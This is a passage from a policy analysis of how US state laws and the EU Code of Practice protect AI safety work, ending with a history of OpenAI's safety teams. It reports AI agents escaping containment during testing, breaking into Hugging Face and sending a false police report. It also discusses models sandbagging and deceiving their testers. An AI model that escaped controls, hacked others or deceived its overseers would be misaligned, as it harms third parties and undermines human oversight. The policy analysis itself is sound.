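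The duties that fall due on fixed dates are steadier but take less work. One person could probably compile a quarterly summary from assessments that colleagues had already made. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment", and the company's framework determines how often it carries out assessments. A developer that checked its internal models every month could switch to yearly checks and have less to summarise.

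Incident reporting has a more serious weakness. The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, and a company with fewer people watching its models will discover fewer. The framework must describe how the company identifies incidents, but the company decides how much monitoring that takes. If a company cuts monitoring, California could therefore receive fewer reports even as incidents increase.

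The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer's status changes only the year after its revenue falls. A developer whose revenue dropped from $700 million in 2027 to $400 million in 2028 would remain a large frontier developer until the end of 2028. From January 2029 it would no longer need a framework. It would still have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it could not be fined under SB 53 for breaching either duty, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

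The leading AI companies are far above this threshold. Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in a single quarter, would have to fall by more than 99% to drop below it. Google and Meta are even less likely to drop below it, because the test counts the revenue of affiliates. The threshold matters more for a start-up that has spent investors' money on a very large model and has few customers. Such a company may be the first to run short of cash, and it could have few legal duties to the state even before then. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

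### What a breach costs

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. In the earlier invented example of a capability-testing group that costs $40 million a year, the maximum penalty for one violation is 2.5% of the group's annual budget. That is the cost of two evaluators for a year, assuming $500,000 each.

A company could commit several violations at once, and the statute does not specify how to count them. Suppose a developer promised four kinds of test for each model, released three models in a year and ran none of the tests. A court might count 12 violations. If the developer also claimed in all three transparency reports that it had run the tests, the court might count 15, for a maximum penalty of $15 million. If there is a 30% chance that the violations are detected and a suit succeeds, the expected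 penalty is $4.5 million. The testing group in the example fell $20 million short of paying for itself, so the company would still save money by closing the group.

Amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis. At the original maximum, the expected penalty for the same 15 violations would have been $45 million, more than enough to cover the shortfall.

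SB 53 also gives California no power to keep a model off the market, so the expected loss of sales, the largest term in the earlier example, is zero. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. However, California's maximum is a fixed amount, so it doesn't shrink when revenue falls, as a fine set as a share of turnover does.

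The chance of detecting violations may also be low. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from an advocacy group, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A July 2025 draft of the law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, but the final version does not require them.

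Ziosi and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favorably in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe the law as a first step that leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and lets public bodies check what the companies say. They still want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

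Layoffs might make violations somewhat easier to detect, because laid-off evaluators know which tests have stopped and have less to fear from their former employer. But a tip is useful to the Attorney General only if the company has broken a promise. If the company amended its framework before stopping the tests, the evaluators would have nothing unlawful to report.

SB 53 therefore does little to protect safety work that a company has decided to cut, but it gives more protection to work the company is unsure about cutting. Managers who want to drop a test must either break a public promise or publicly explain why they are withdrawing it, and some may decide that the saving isn't worth the embarrassment.

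### New York's faster reports

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it as similar to California's SB 53, with two main differences. RAISE requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than 15 days, and to write more detailed frameworks.

Like the EU code's deadlines, the shortest state deadline requires people who can start at once. A 15-day deadline gives managers time to pull engineers off other projects to work out what a model did. Developers have to meet the shortest deadline when an incident affects users across the country, so in practice it will be the standard for most large developers. It probably protects a rota of trained people more than a department, since those on call can have other jobs for most of the year.

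The longer framework could protect safety budgets better. If New York's regulators insist on detail, a developer will find it harder to use phrases like "as appropriate", and a cut is more likely to contradict the framework. But New York does not choose the tests either, and a developer can write a detailed framework for a small safety programme.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. If more states pass such laws, a developer will face more possible penalties, but most will be for breaking the same set of promises that the developer wrote for itself.

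### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring verification. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but its framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. Every large frontier developer must then hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance.

According to METR, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. It cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, but can require security measures such as holding reviews on the developer's premises.

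In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor also describes material deviations and the reasons for them, recommends corrections and assesses the developer's internal controls. Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public. The redacted version also goes to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

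SB 315, like SB 53, sets no level of safety that a model must reach, so the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. METR points out that nothing in the statute directs the auditor to assess whether a model is safe.

A developer might, for example, promise to test for biological risk with a multiple-choice quiz on virology. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the quiz, recorded the score and published it. The developer would pass the audit even if the quiz is a poor guide to whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A more ambitious developer that promised a month of laboratory trials but ran only three weeks would have to explain the deviation.

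Still, a procedural audit would catch some of the cuts that SB 53 is likely to miss. If a developer dismissed its evaluators and quietly stopped running promised tests, the auditor would find that those tests had no results and would have to report why. A published report that the company skipped its biological tests because the staff had left would embarrass the company and be useful to an Attorney General.

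The audit is also an expense that a developer cannot lawfully cut. The developer must obtain one every year, whatever it releases, and failing to do so is itself a violation. A missing audit would be easy to notice because its summary would be missing too. The company also needs some staff of its own to keep records during the year and answer the auditor's questions.

The money spent on an audit goes mostly to auditors and record-keepers. If an audit cost $3 million (an invented figure), the company would have to pay it even in a bad year, and might take the money from optional research. A shorter framework would also be cheaper to audit. The audit requirement makes breaking a promise riskier for the company, which gives it another reason to promise less.

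Illinois's audits could raise the expected combined penalty by making violations more likely to be detected. METR describes the maximum fines in the other two states as similar to California's. Suppose each state counted the skipped tests in the earlier example as 15 violations, for about $45 million in total fines, and the audit raised the chance of detection from 30% to 60%. The expected penalty would then be $27 million, more than the $20 million the company saves by closing the testing group. This assumes maximum penalties in every state, which courts may well refuse to impose. The company could also avoid all of these penalties by amending its framework before the cut.

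SB 315 has one rule that resembles a condition of market access. From 2027, a large developer may operate a frontier model in Illinois only if it has a disclosure statement on file, renews it each year and pays a share of the state's administrative costs. But the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The rule also concerns paperwork, so Illinois cannot use it to withdraw a model whose developer has stopped testing properly.

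A downturn in 2027 would come before the first audit. That year, developers would have only California's and New York's frameworks to follow, with no yearly outside check on whether they did.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53

California considered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, to be below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the attack.

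SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and three of them clearly do not fit this incident. Two of the three, on stolen weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury, and nobody died or was injured. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's own investigation found the attackers had reached five customer datasets.

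The remaining part comes closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents bypassed controls that should have isolated them from the internet, but they did so during a cybersecurity evaluation. The exclusion might not apply, because the evaluation was arguably meant to bring out hacking skills and not deception of OpenAI. Even then, the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely.

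The EU has a lower threshold for reporting incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, though future ones may not be.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, earlier sponsored a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed it.

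This gap affects budgets as well as disclosure. A developer can release models without the people who contain and monitor them during training and testing. If even a break-in at another company does not trigger a reporting duty, a developer that cuts these people is unlikely to be questioned under SB 53 unless its framework promised specific containment measures.

### OpenAI's proposed amendments

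On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major developer to ask for changes. The company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

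If California adopted this proposal, monitoring unreleased models would itself become a legal requirement. The duty would last as long as a company trained and tested models, even if it released nothing. A developer could not remove it by amending its framework, so the proposal could protect safety work from cuts better than anything now in SB 53. The strength of that protection would depend on whether the amendment defined adequate monitoring. If it only required some monitoring, a company could cut back to the cheapest version and still comply.

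OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face attack but not some other incidents. For example, a draft complaint by four nonprofits, discussed below, cites a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. That false report involved no security controls or confidential information, so a developer would have no duty under this definition to watch for such behaviour.

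The company's motives are probably mixed. It had already promised more monitoring after the attack, so the duty it asked for would add little to its costs. The same was true of Anthropic when it endorsed SB 53.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, acted without waiting for an amendment. He subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation of the break-in (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and on 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

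The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the law of public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, but does not mention SB 53. Public nuisance law deals with interference with rights that a community shares. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices of any kind, as well as unfair or fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

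The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, breaking its internal policies and putting growth ahead of safety.

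According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the allegation is accurate, California learned the larger number from an investigation that followed one very visible attack, rather than from the routine reports that SB 53 requires.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

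The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. At a combined $5,000 per violation, a court would have to find 4,000 violations for the penalties to equal the $20 million shortfall in the earlier example. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. Those profits could be a larger sum, but they may be hard to calculate for experiments on unreleased models.

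The request that matters most for safety budgets is a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. The order could, for instance, require OpenAI to continuously monitor every test that gives agents network access. OpenAI could not change the order by rewriting its framework. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and it would come only after an attack and a lawsuit that may take years.

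Private groups also want to use the Unfair Competition Law. In November 2026 four nonprofits prepared Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can recover. If courts accept such claims, more people will be able to challenge a developer that lets its safeguards weaken.

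California's suit claims both deception and nuisance. A company can protect itself against a deception claim by promising less, as it can under SB 53. But a nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so a developer that cut its monitoring team, amended its framework and announced the change honestly could still face one if its AI agents then attacked somebody.

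## Alignment and interpretability research, which no law names

The EU and state rules cover tests, security and incident reports in some detail, but none requires developers to do alignment or interpretability research. The EU's code of practice creates some demand for this research, because a developer may need the results to assess its models properly. That demand probably protects research that testers can use now, but it does little for research that might only become useful in five years.

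### Ten safety functions under the rules

In the table below, "required" means that a developer that did none of the work would break a state law, the AI Act or a commitment under the Code. The state laws often require work only "on the developer's terms", because the developer writes its own framework. "Indirectly supported" means that a text mentions the work, or a problem specific to it, but a developer could comply without doing the work.

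| Safety function | EU rules | State laws | What the texts contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Required | Required, on the developer's terms | The Code demands state-of-the-art tests; state frameworks must cover capability thresholds |
| Security of the weights | Required | Required, on the developer's terms | The Code lists specific protections; state frameworks must cover unreleased weights |
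| Incident reporting | Required | Required | Both set deadlines |
| Misuse monitoring | Required | Indirectly supported | The Code requires monitoring after release; state frameworks must cover how the developer identifies incidents |
| Testing for deception and loss of control | Required | Required, on the developer's terms | Loss of control is one of the Code's four fixed risks and part of the states' definition of catastrophic risk |
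| Interpretability | Indirectly supported | Untouched | The Code gives testers access to a model's internal activity "as appropriate" |
| Model organisms | Indirectly supported | Untouched | One of the Code's example test methods |
| Methods for supervising stronger models | Indirectly supported | Indirectly supported | Both mention models that get around human oversight |
| Alignment theory | Untouched | Untouched | No duty or example calls for it |
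| Outside research grants | Indirectly supported | Untouched | Support for outside scientific study is one of the Code's example monitoring methods |

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving people, so they can study it. Methods for supervising stronger models let people check work they cannot fully follow. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to solve the problem of checking such work. In one supervision method, called debate, two copies of a model argue against each other and a person judges which is right.

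The New York State Senate (2026) text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat SB 53's ten framework subjects. The last subject is the risk from a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This is the closest the state laws come to alignment. A developer could cover it without doing any research, by describing who may use its unreleased models and who reviews what those models do.

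### The case that the Code reaches research

The strongest argument that the law protects research starts with how the European Commission's Code describes loss of control. Every full assessment must cover this risk, which the Code traces to causes that alignment researchers study, such as misalignment with human intent, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking.

The Code also requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. Its definition of deception includes a model noticing that it is being evaluated and deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell sandbagging from real inability, and so may have to look inside the model. The Code provides for that by giving evaluation teams access, where appropriate, to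 activations, the internal signals that interpretability researchers analyse. Its examples of sound testing include techniques that make a model's reasoning legible and techniques that measure or reduce its ability to evade oversight.

The results of these tests affect whether the company can sell the model because, when judging whether the risks are acceptable, it must allow a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that a model might subvert. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk and describe the safeguards it would then need. Suppose a developer expects that in 18 months its models will reach a level at which they could deceive their overseers, and it has no safeguard that would work. It will have to withhold those models unless someone finds one, so it has a commercial reason to pay for the research now, even in a bad year.

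This argument is fairly convincing for applied work. A developer that laid off everyone who could analyse a model's internals might struggle to show that its deception tests were state of the art. The AI Office would have reason to ask about those tests, since it has already requested information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A developer needs a working method but doesn't have to discover it itself. It can take a technique from a university or a competitor and employ two engineers to run it. The Code encourages sharing, noting the "advantages of collaborative efficiency" when companies pool test methods and infrastructure. A developer can also choose looser criteria for acceptable risk, if it can justify them, or delay the more capable model that would have needed the new safeguard, which a company short of money might be doing anyway.

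This argument supports alignment theory least. A mathematical account of how goals form in a learning system may eventually matter more than any current test, but a developer cannot use it in next month's Model Report. The Code's commitment to "appropriate" resources doesn't help either, because it covers only the people who assess and manage the risks of the company's own models.

State law may also protect research through a company's own safety framework, because a research promise made there could become binding under SB 53. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Amazon describes supporting academic work on alignment through research awards and university centres. Amazon specifies no amount, however, so a handful of small awards would arguably satisfy such a promise. The company could also delete the passage, because research is not one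 of the ten subjects a framework must cover.

### Why recital (f) encourages research without requiring it

Recital (f) of the Code is the only passage that addresses safety research in general. In it, signatories recognise that the Code "should encourage" developers to "advance the state of the art in AI safety and security". Someone defending a research budget inside a company would naturally quote it.

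Recitals come before the operative part of an EU text and explain its purpose. They help officials and courts interpret ambiguous provisions, but they do not create duties. Accordingly, the Code's signatories "recognise" things in the recitals, "commit" to them in the commitments, and "will" do them in the detailed measures. No commitment or measure turns the encouragement in recital (f) into a task with an amount to spend or a result to deliver. Legislators can write such a task, as some have for medicines and electricity.

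Recital (f) could still decide a close dispute. The Code requires "appropriate" safeguards, and its examples include some that are still emerging, such as ways to see into a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer said that an older safeguard was good enough, an official could cite the recital in favour of the newer one, but could not use it to object to the developer closing its interpretability group.

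A developer cutting costs could also quote the recital, which treats a method that achieves equal or better safety more efficiently as an advance in the state of the art. A company that replaced ten evaluators with an automated test of the same quality could therefore present the cut as innovation that the Code encourages.

California's law has a similar passage about disclosure. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to publish reports that match or exceed industry best practice, according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

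### If every developer cut research together

Two definitions determine whether the Code's standard for tests would keep rising in a downturn. Best practice means the methods that developers of the most capable models accept as the best available at a given time. State of the art means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". In its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, METR interprets the Code as requiring them to meet and exceed best practice.

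When one developer cuts research, it still has to follow the standard that the others keep moving, but a downturn could lead all of them to cut at once. If they all stopped building model organisms to check whether their tests would catch a deceptive model, best practice would not change immediately, because a developer can accept that a method is the best one without using it. But after a few years without it, developers might say that it had never been worth the money, and the standard could fall because their acceptance defines best practice.

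The company policies that these laws accept today include little alignment work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and finds nine common elements, including capability thresholds, weight security, safeguards for released models and accountability. None of the nine is research. Only three of the policies, those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, list misalignment or loss of control as a threat.

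The state of the art is harder to lower, because a published method stays published when its inventors lose their jobs. But it could stop advancing while models keep changing. A test that catches sandbagging in this year's models may miss it in models two years from now. If nobody invents a better test, the old one remains the state of the art and a developer that runs it can say that it meets the standard, so the same legal wording would provide less protection.

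The safety margin ought to limit this problem. A developer with outdated tests should be less sure of its results, so it should need a wider margin before it judges a model acceptable. A strict AI Office could insist on that and make the lack of research expensive, but only if it knew the tests were outdated. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the office could tell. They wrote that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" there, and called for a foresight unit and regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years.

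The main reply to the worry about a collective cut is that universities, nonprofits and government institutes also do this research, and that their continued publishing would maintain the standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives some support for this, since much of the research it lists on alignment safety cases (structured arguments that a model is under control) comes from outside the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute published a safety case based on debate and, with Redwood Research, produced another for AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned.

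None of the listed work had been through formal peer review, so a developer could dispute whether a given paper represents the forefront. Even so, the reply seems mostly right about interpretability. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that academics can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models. Public institutes could also hire some of the people developers dismiss. The experts who led the Code's drafting say the UK institute has already recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

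Outsiders are less able to replace research that needs the newest unreleased models, or results that developers have not shared. Public money may run short in the same recession. SB 53 provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but that part of the law takes effect only if California funds it.

If outside research does keep the standard high, it protects the quality of the tests. It does little to protect a developer's own researchers, because the developer can meet a high standard with other people's discoveries. That may even give managers a reason to cut those researchers first.

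The state laws do less to keep safety practices from declining. They require a developer's framework to cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but they don't mention the forefront of research. If the industry's consensus weakened, little in those laws would stop the frameworks from weakening too, unless a standards body had written down the stronger practice.

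### How developers divide their research

There is little public data on how developers split their safety staff between tests and research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week, but the estimate doesn't separate tests from research. Publications give a better but older picture.

Delaney and colleagues sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one (39%) were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 19 (24%) were about interpretability. Ten were about making models robust to unusual inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations. Only one used model organisms. None was specifically about risks from interacting AI systems or controlling untrusted models.

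Developers were therefore publishing twice as many papers on interpretability as on evaluations when no law required either. This is evidence that optional research can do well without a mandate when money is plentiful. The comparison understates evaluation work because it leaves out results that companies didn't publish or released in a form other than a paper. The largest category also has commercial value, since human feedback makes models more helpful as well as safer. Its private value in the cost inequality is therefore high, and it would probably survive a downturn better than interpretability would.

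Across the field, safety research has moved towards work closer to products. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, of which 2,182 were about safety. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability and related work fell from 56% to 33% of the safety papers. Agent foundations, a branch of theory about how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 18% to 1%. The combined share of robustness, defences against misuse, capability control and threat analysis rose from 18% to 60%.

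The shares can mislead because the field grew so fast. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers at these conferences, while the conferences nearly tripled in size. By a rough calculation from these figures, interpretability went from about 20 papers a year to more than 400, and even agent foundations did not fall in number of papers. New work on defences and threats grew faster. The mandates cannot explain much of this, since they came late in the period or after it. Chatbots with millions of users, some of whom try to misuse them, are a likelier cause.

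Rising budgets have hidden the shrinking share of research that goes to interpretability and theory. If a downturn stopped budgets from rising and that share kept shrinking, both fields would also lose researchers.

### Whether compliance feeds research or displaces it

Some writers expect compliance to improve safety work. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt "measurably safer practices". Delaney and colleagues count regulation among three incentives for safety research, with reputation and usefulness. In their example, rules make companies explain an AI system's decisions, and the techniques a company develops to comply might also help it understand its models and prevent accidents.

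Delaney and colleagues also identified three research areas where they did not expect developers' incentives to grow much. These were model organisms, safety among interacting AI systems, and safety by design, which means developing models with built-in guarantees such as formal proofs. Ten months later, the Code included something close to each. Its example test methods include model organisms, and its example safeguards include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents" and techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Regulation can evidently draw attention to neglected research, but all three are listed only as examples, so a developer that considered them and chose a cheaper method would still comply.

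Silva describes how the same influence could narrow research. Developers' safety frameworks determine which evaluations get built, and those evaluations then shape which research can get funded and published. Silva is concerned with racial harm, which most frameworks leave out, but the mechanism would apply equally to alignment theory. A manager who has to fill in a Model Report will value a researcher who can improve a test over one who questions whether tests can show that a model is safe.

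Neither side has data from a company whose budget was falling. Both effects may well occur together, with companies spending compliance money on the research most closely related to the tests and taking money away from other research.

### Cutting 40 people from a safety staff of 100

In a hypothetical example, a developer with 100 people working on safety decides to cut 40. Without a legal mandate, it keeps the work that customers pay for or would miss, so it protects its misuse filters and security and cuts its testing group by more than half.

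Now suppose a mandate applies, and the company's lawyers conclude it needs at least 16 testers and nine people to handle incidents. The staff it already planned to keep for misuse monitoring and security are enough to comply. Management still wants to save 40 salaries.

| Invented staff numbers | Before the cut | After, no mandate | After, with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | 25 | 10 | 16 |
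| Misuse monitoring | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Security of the weights | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Incident response | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Interpretability | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Supervising stronger models | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Alignment theory and outside grants | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The mandate saves eight jobs in testing and incident response, which is an example of lock-in. Because the size of the cut is fixed, eight researchers lose their jobs instead. Research shrinks from 30 people to four. Without the mandate, it would have shrunk to 12. The theory group disappears with or without the mandate.

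The result depends heavily on two assumptions. If the company could comply with ten testers and seven people handling incidents, the mandate would change nothing, because the company would have kept that many anyway. If management responded by cutting 32 people instead of 40, and covered the other eight salaries from its marketing budget, all 12 researchers would stay.

A stricter reading of "state of the art" would change which researchers keep their jobs. Suppose the AI Office accepted deception tests only if they examined the model's internals, and the company needed four interpretability researchers to run them. Their work would then be required, and the company would have to cut the three people still studying how to supervise stronger models. The four would keep their jobs but spend much of their time testing the next release.

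## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI closed three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. No law requires most of the work they did. A fourth team, Preparedness, tested models for dangerous capabilities, and the EU and California now require such testing. OpenAI still does this work, although it and the Financial Times disagree about whether the team still exists. The pattern roughly fits the idea that safety laws protect required work but not optional research. It is limited evidence, because OpenAI closed two of the three teams before any of the laws applied to it and was growing fast the whole time.

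### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had acquired by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not specify whether the team would receive an equal share each year.

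The team apparently did not get even that. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips and had never come close to providing the 20%.

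Sutskever and Leike, the team's leaders, left in the same week. Trends MENA's *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks* says OpenAI had begun dissolving the team weeks earlier and moving its members to other projects and research, so the closure may have contributed to the resignations. More researchers left over the summer. In August, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, that the company had lost nearly half of its roughly 30 specialists in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

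No law required OpenAI to keep its 20% pledge. If a developer put such a pledge in its SB 53 framework today, California's Attorney General could compare the promised number with the actual one, at least until the developer amended the framework. That would be much easier than proving that resources were not "appropriate".

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. OpenAI dissolved the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage had run into problems over research he wanted to publish. He said OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would take over the team's economic research, but did not say where the other staff would go.

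Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, described its end in 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company let members of AGI Readiness and Superalignment look for other jobs at OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Campbell left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. A company can therefore let staff look for other jobs internally and still end a safety function, and if they all moved, the loss would not show in its total headcount.

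OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher. The company said the team worked to keep its AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". In February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had moved the team's members to other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and left OpenAI in July 2026.

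Zico Kolter, who leads the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 that other teams were doing some of the work of the closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* reports that Kolter described separate groups for safeguards and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, the rules for model behaviour, and investigations. OpenAI was still doing alignment research, but the figure of about 200 does not show how many of those people were doing work that no law requires.

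### Preparedness before and after the laws

Preparedness also began without a legal mandate. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, set it up in 2023 to assess models for catastrophic risks before release, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. At the end of that year, OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with Preparedness, Superalignment and a third team, Safety Systems, which handled the safe release of models, according to The Verge's *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023).

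The team's work directly informed release decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, the advisory group concluded from test results that one version of GPT-5 had reached the High level. Preparedness then compiled a report on the safeguards, and outside testers tried to defeat them.

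OpenAI's preparedness team changed leaders often. OpenAI reassigned its leader, Mądry, in mid-2024, and two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, took over preparedness. Weng left the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Quiñonero Candela stepped down in April 2025. He later moved to recruiting. The team then had no dedicated permanent head, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

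In late December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. There are two reasons to doubt that SB 53 prompted the search. The EU's duties had already applied to new models for almost five months while the post stood empty, and Fortune (2025) reported that the job covered harms such as damage to users' mental health, which SB 53 does not address. The Verge reported in *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* that OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from a safety job at Anthropic.

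OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its legal framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. In it, OpenAI promises state-of-the-art evaluations before release and response teams that investigate incidents. The chapter on assessing risks does not assign the evaluations to Preparedness or any other named team, so OpenAI could divide Preparedness without breaking those promises.

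The older Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI (2026) says it includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If money ran short, OpenAI could probably drop those practices more easily than anything in the newer document, which it has designated as its framework under California law.

### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly called the change "streamlining" before its planned share sale. Chief executive Sam Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), nobody appeared to have lost a job.

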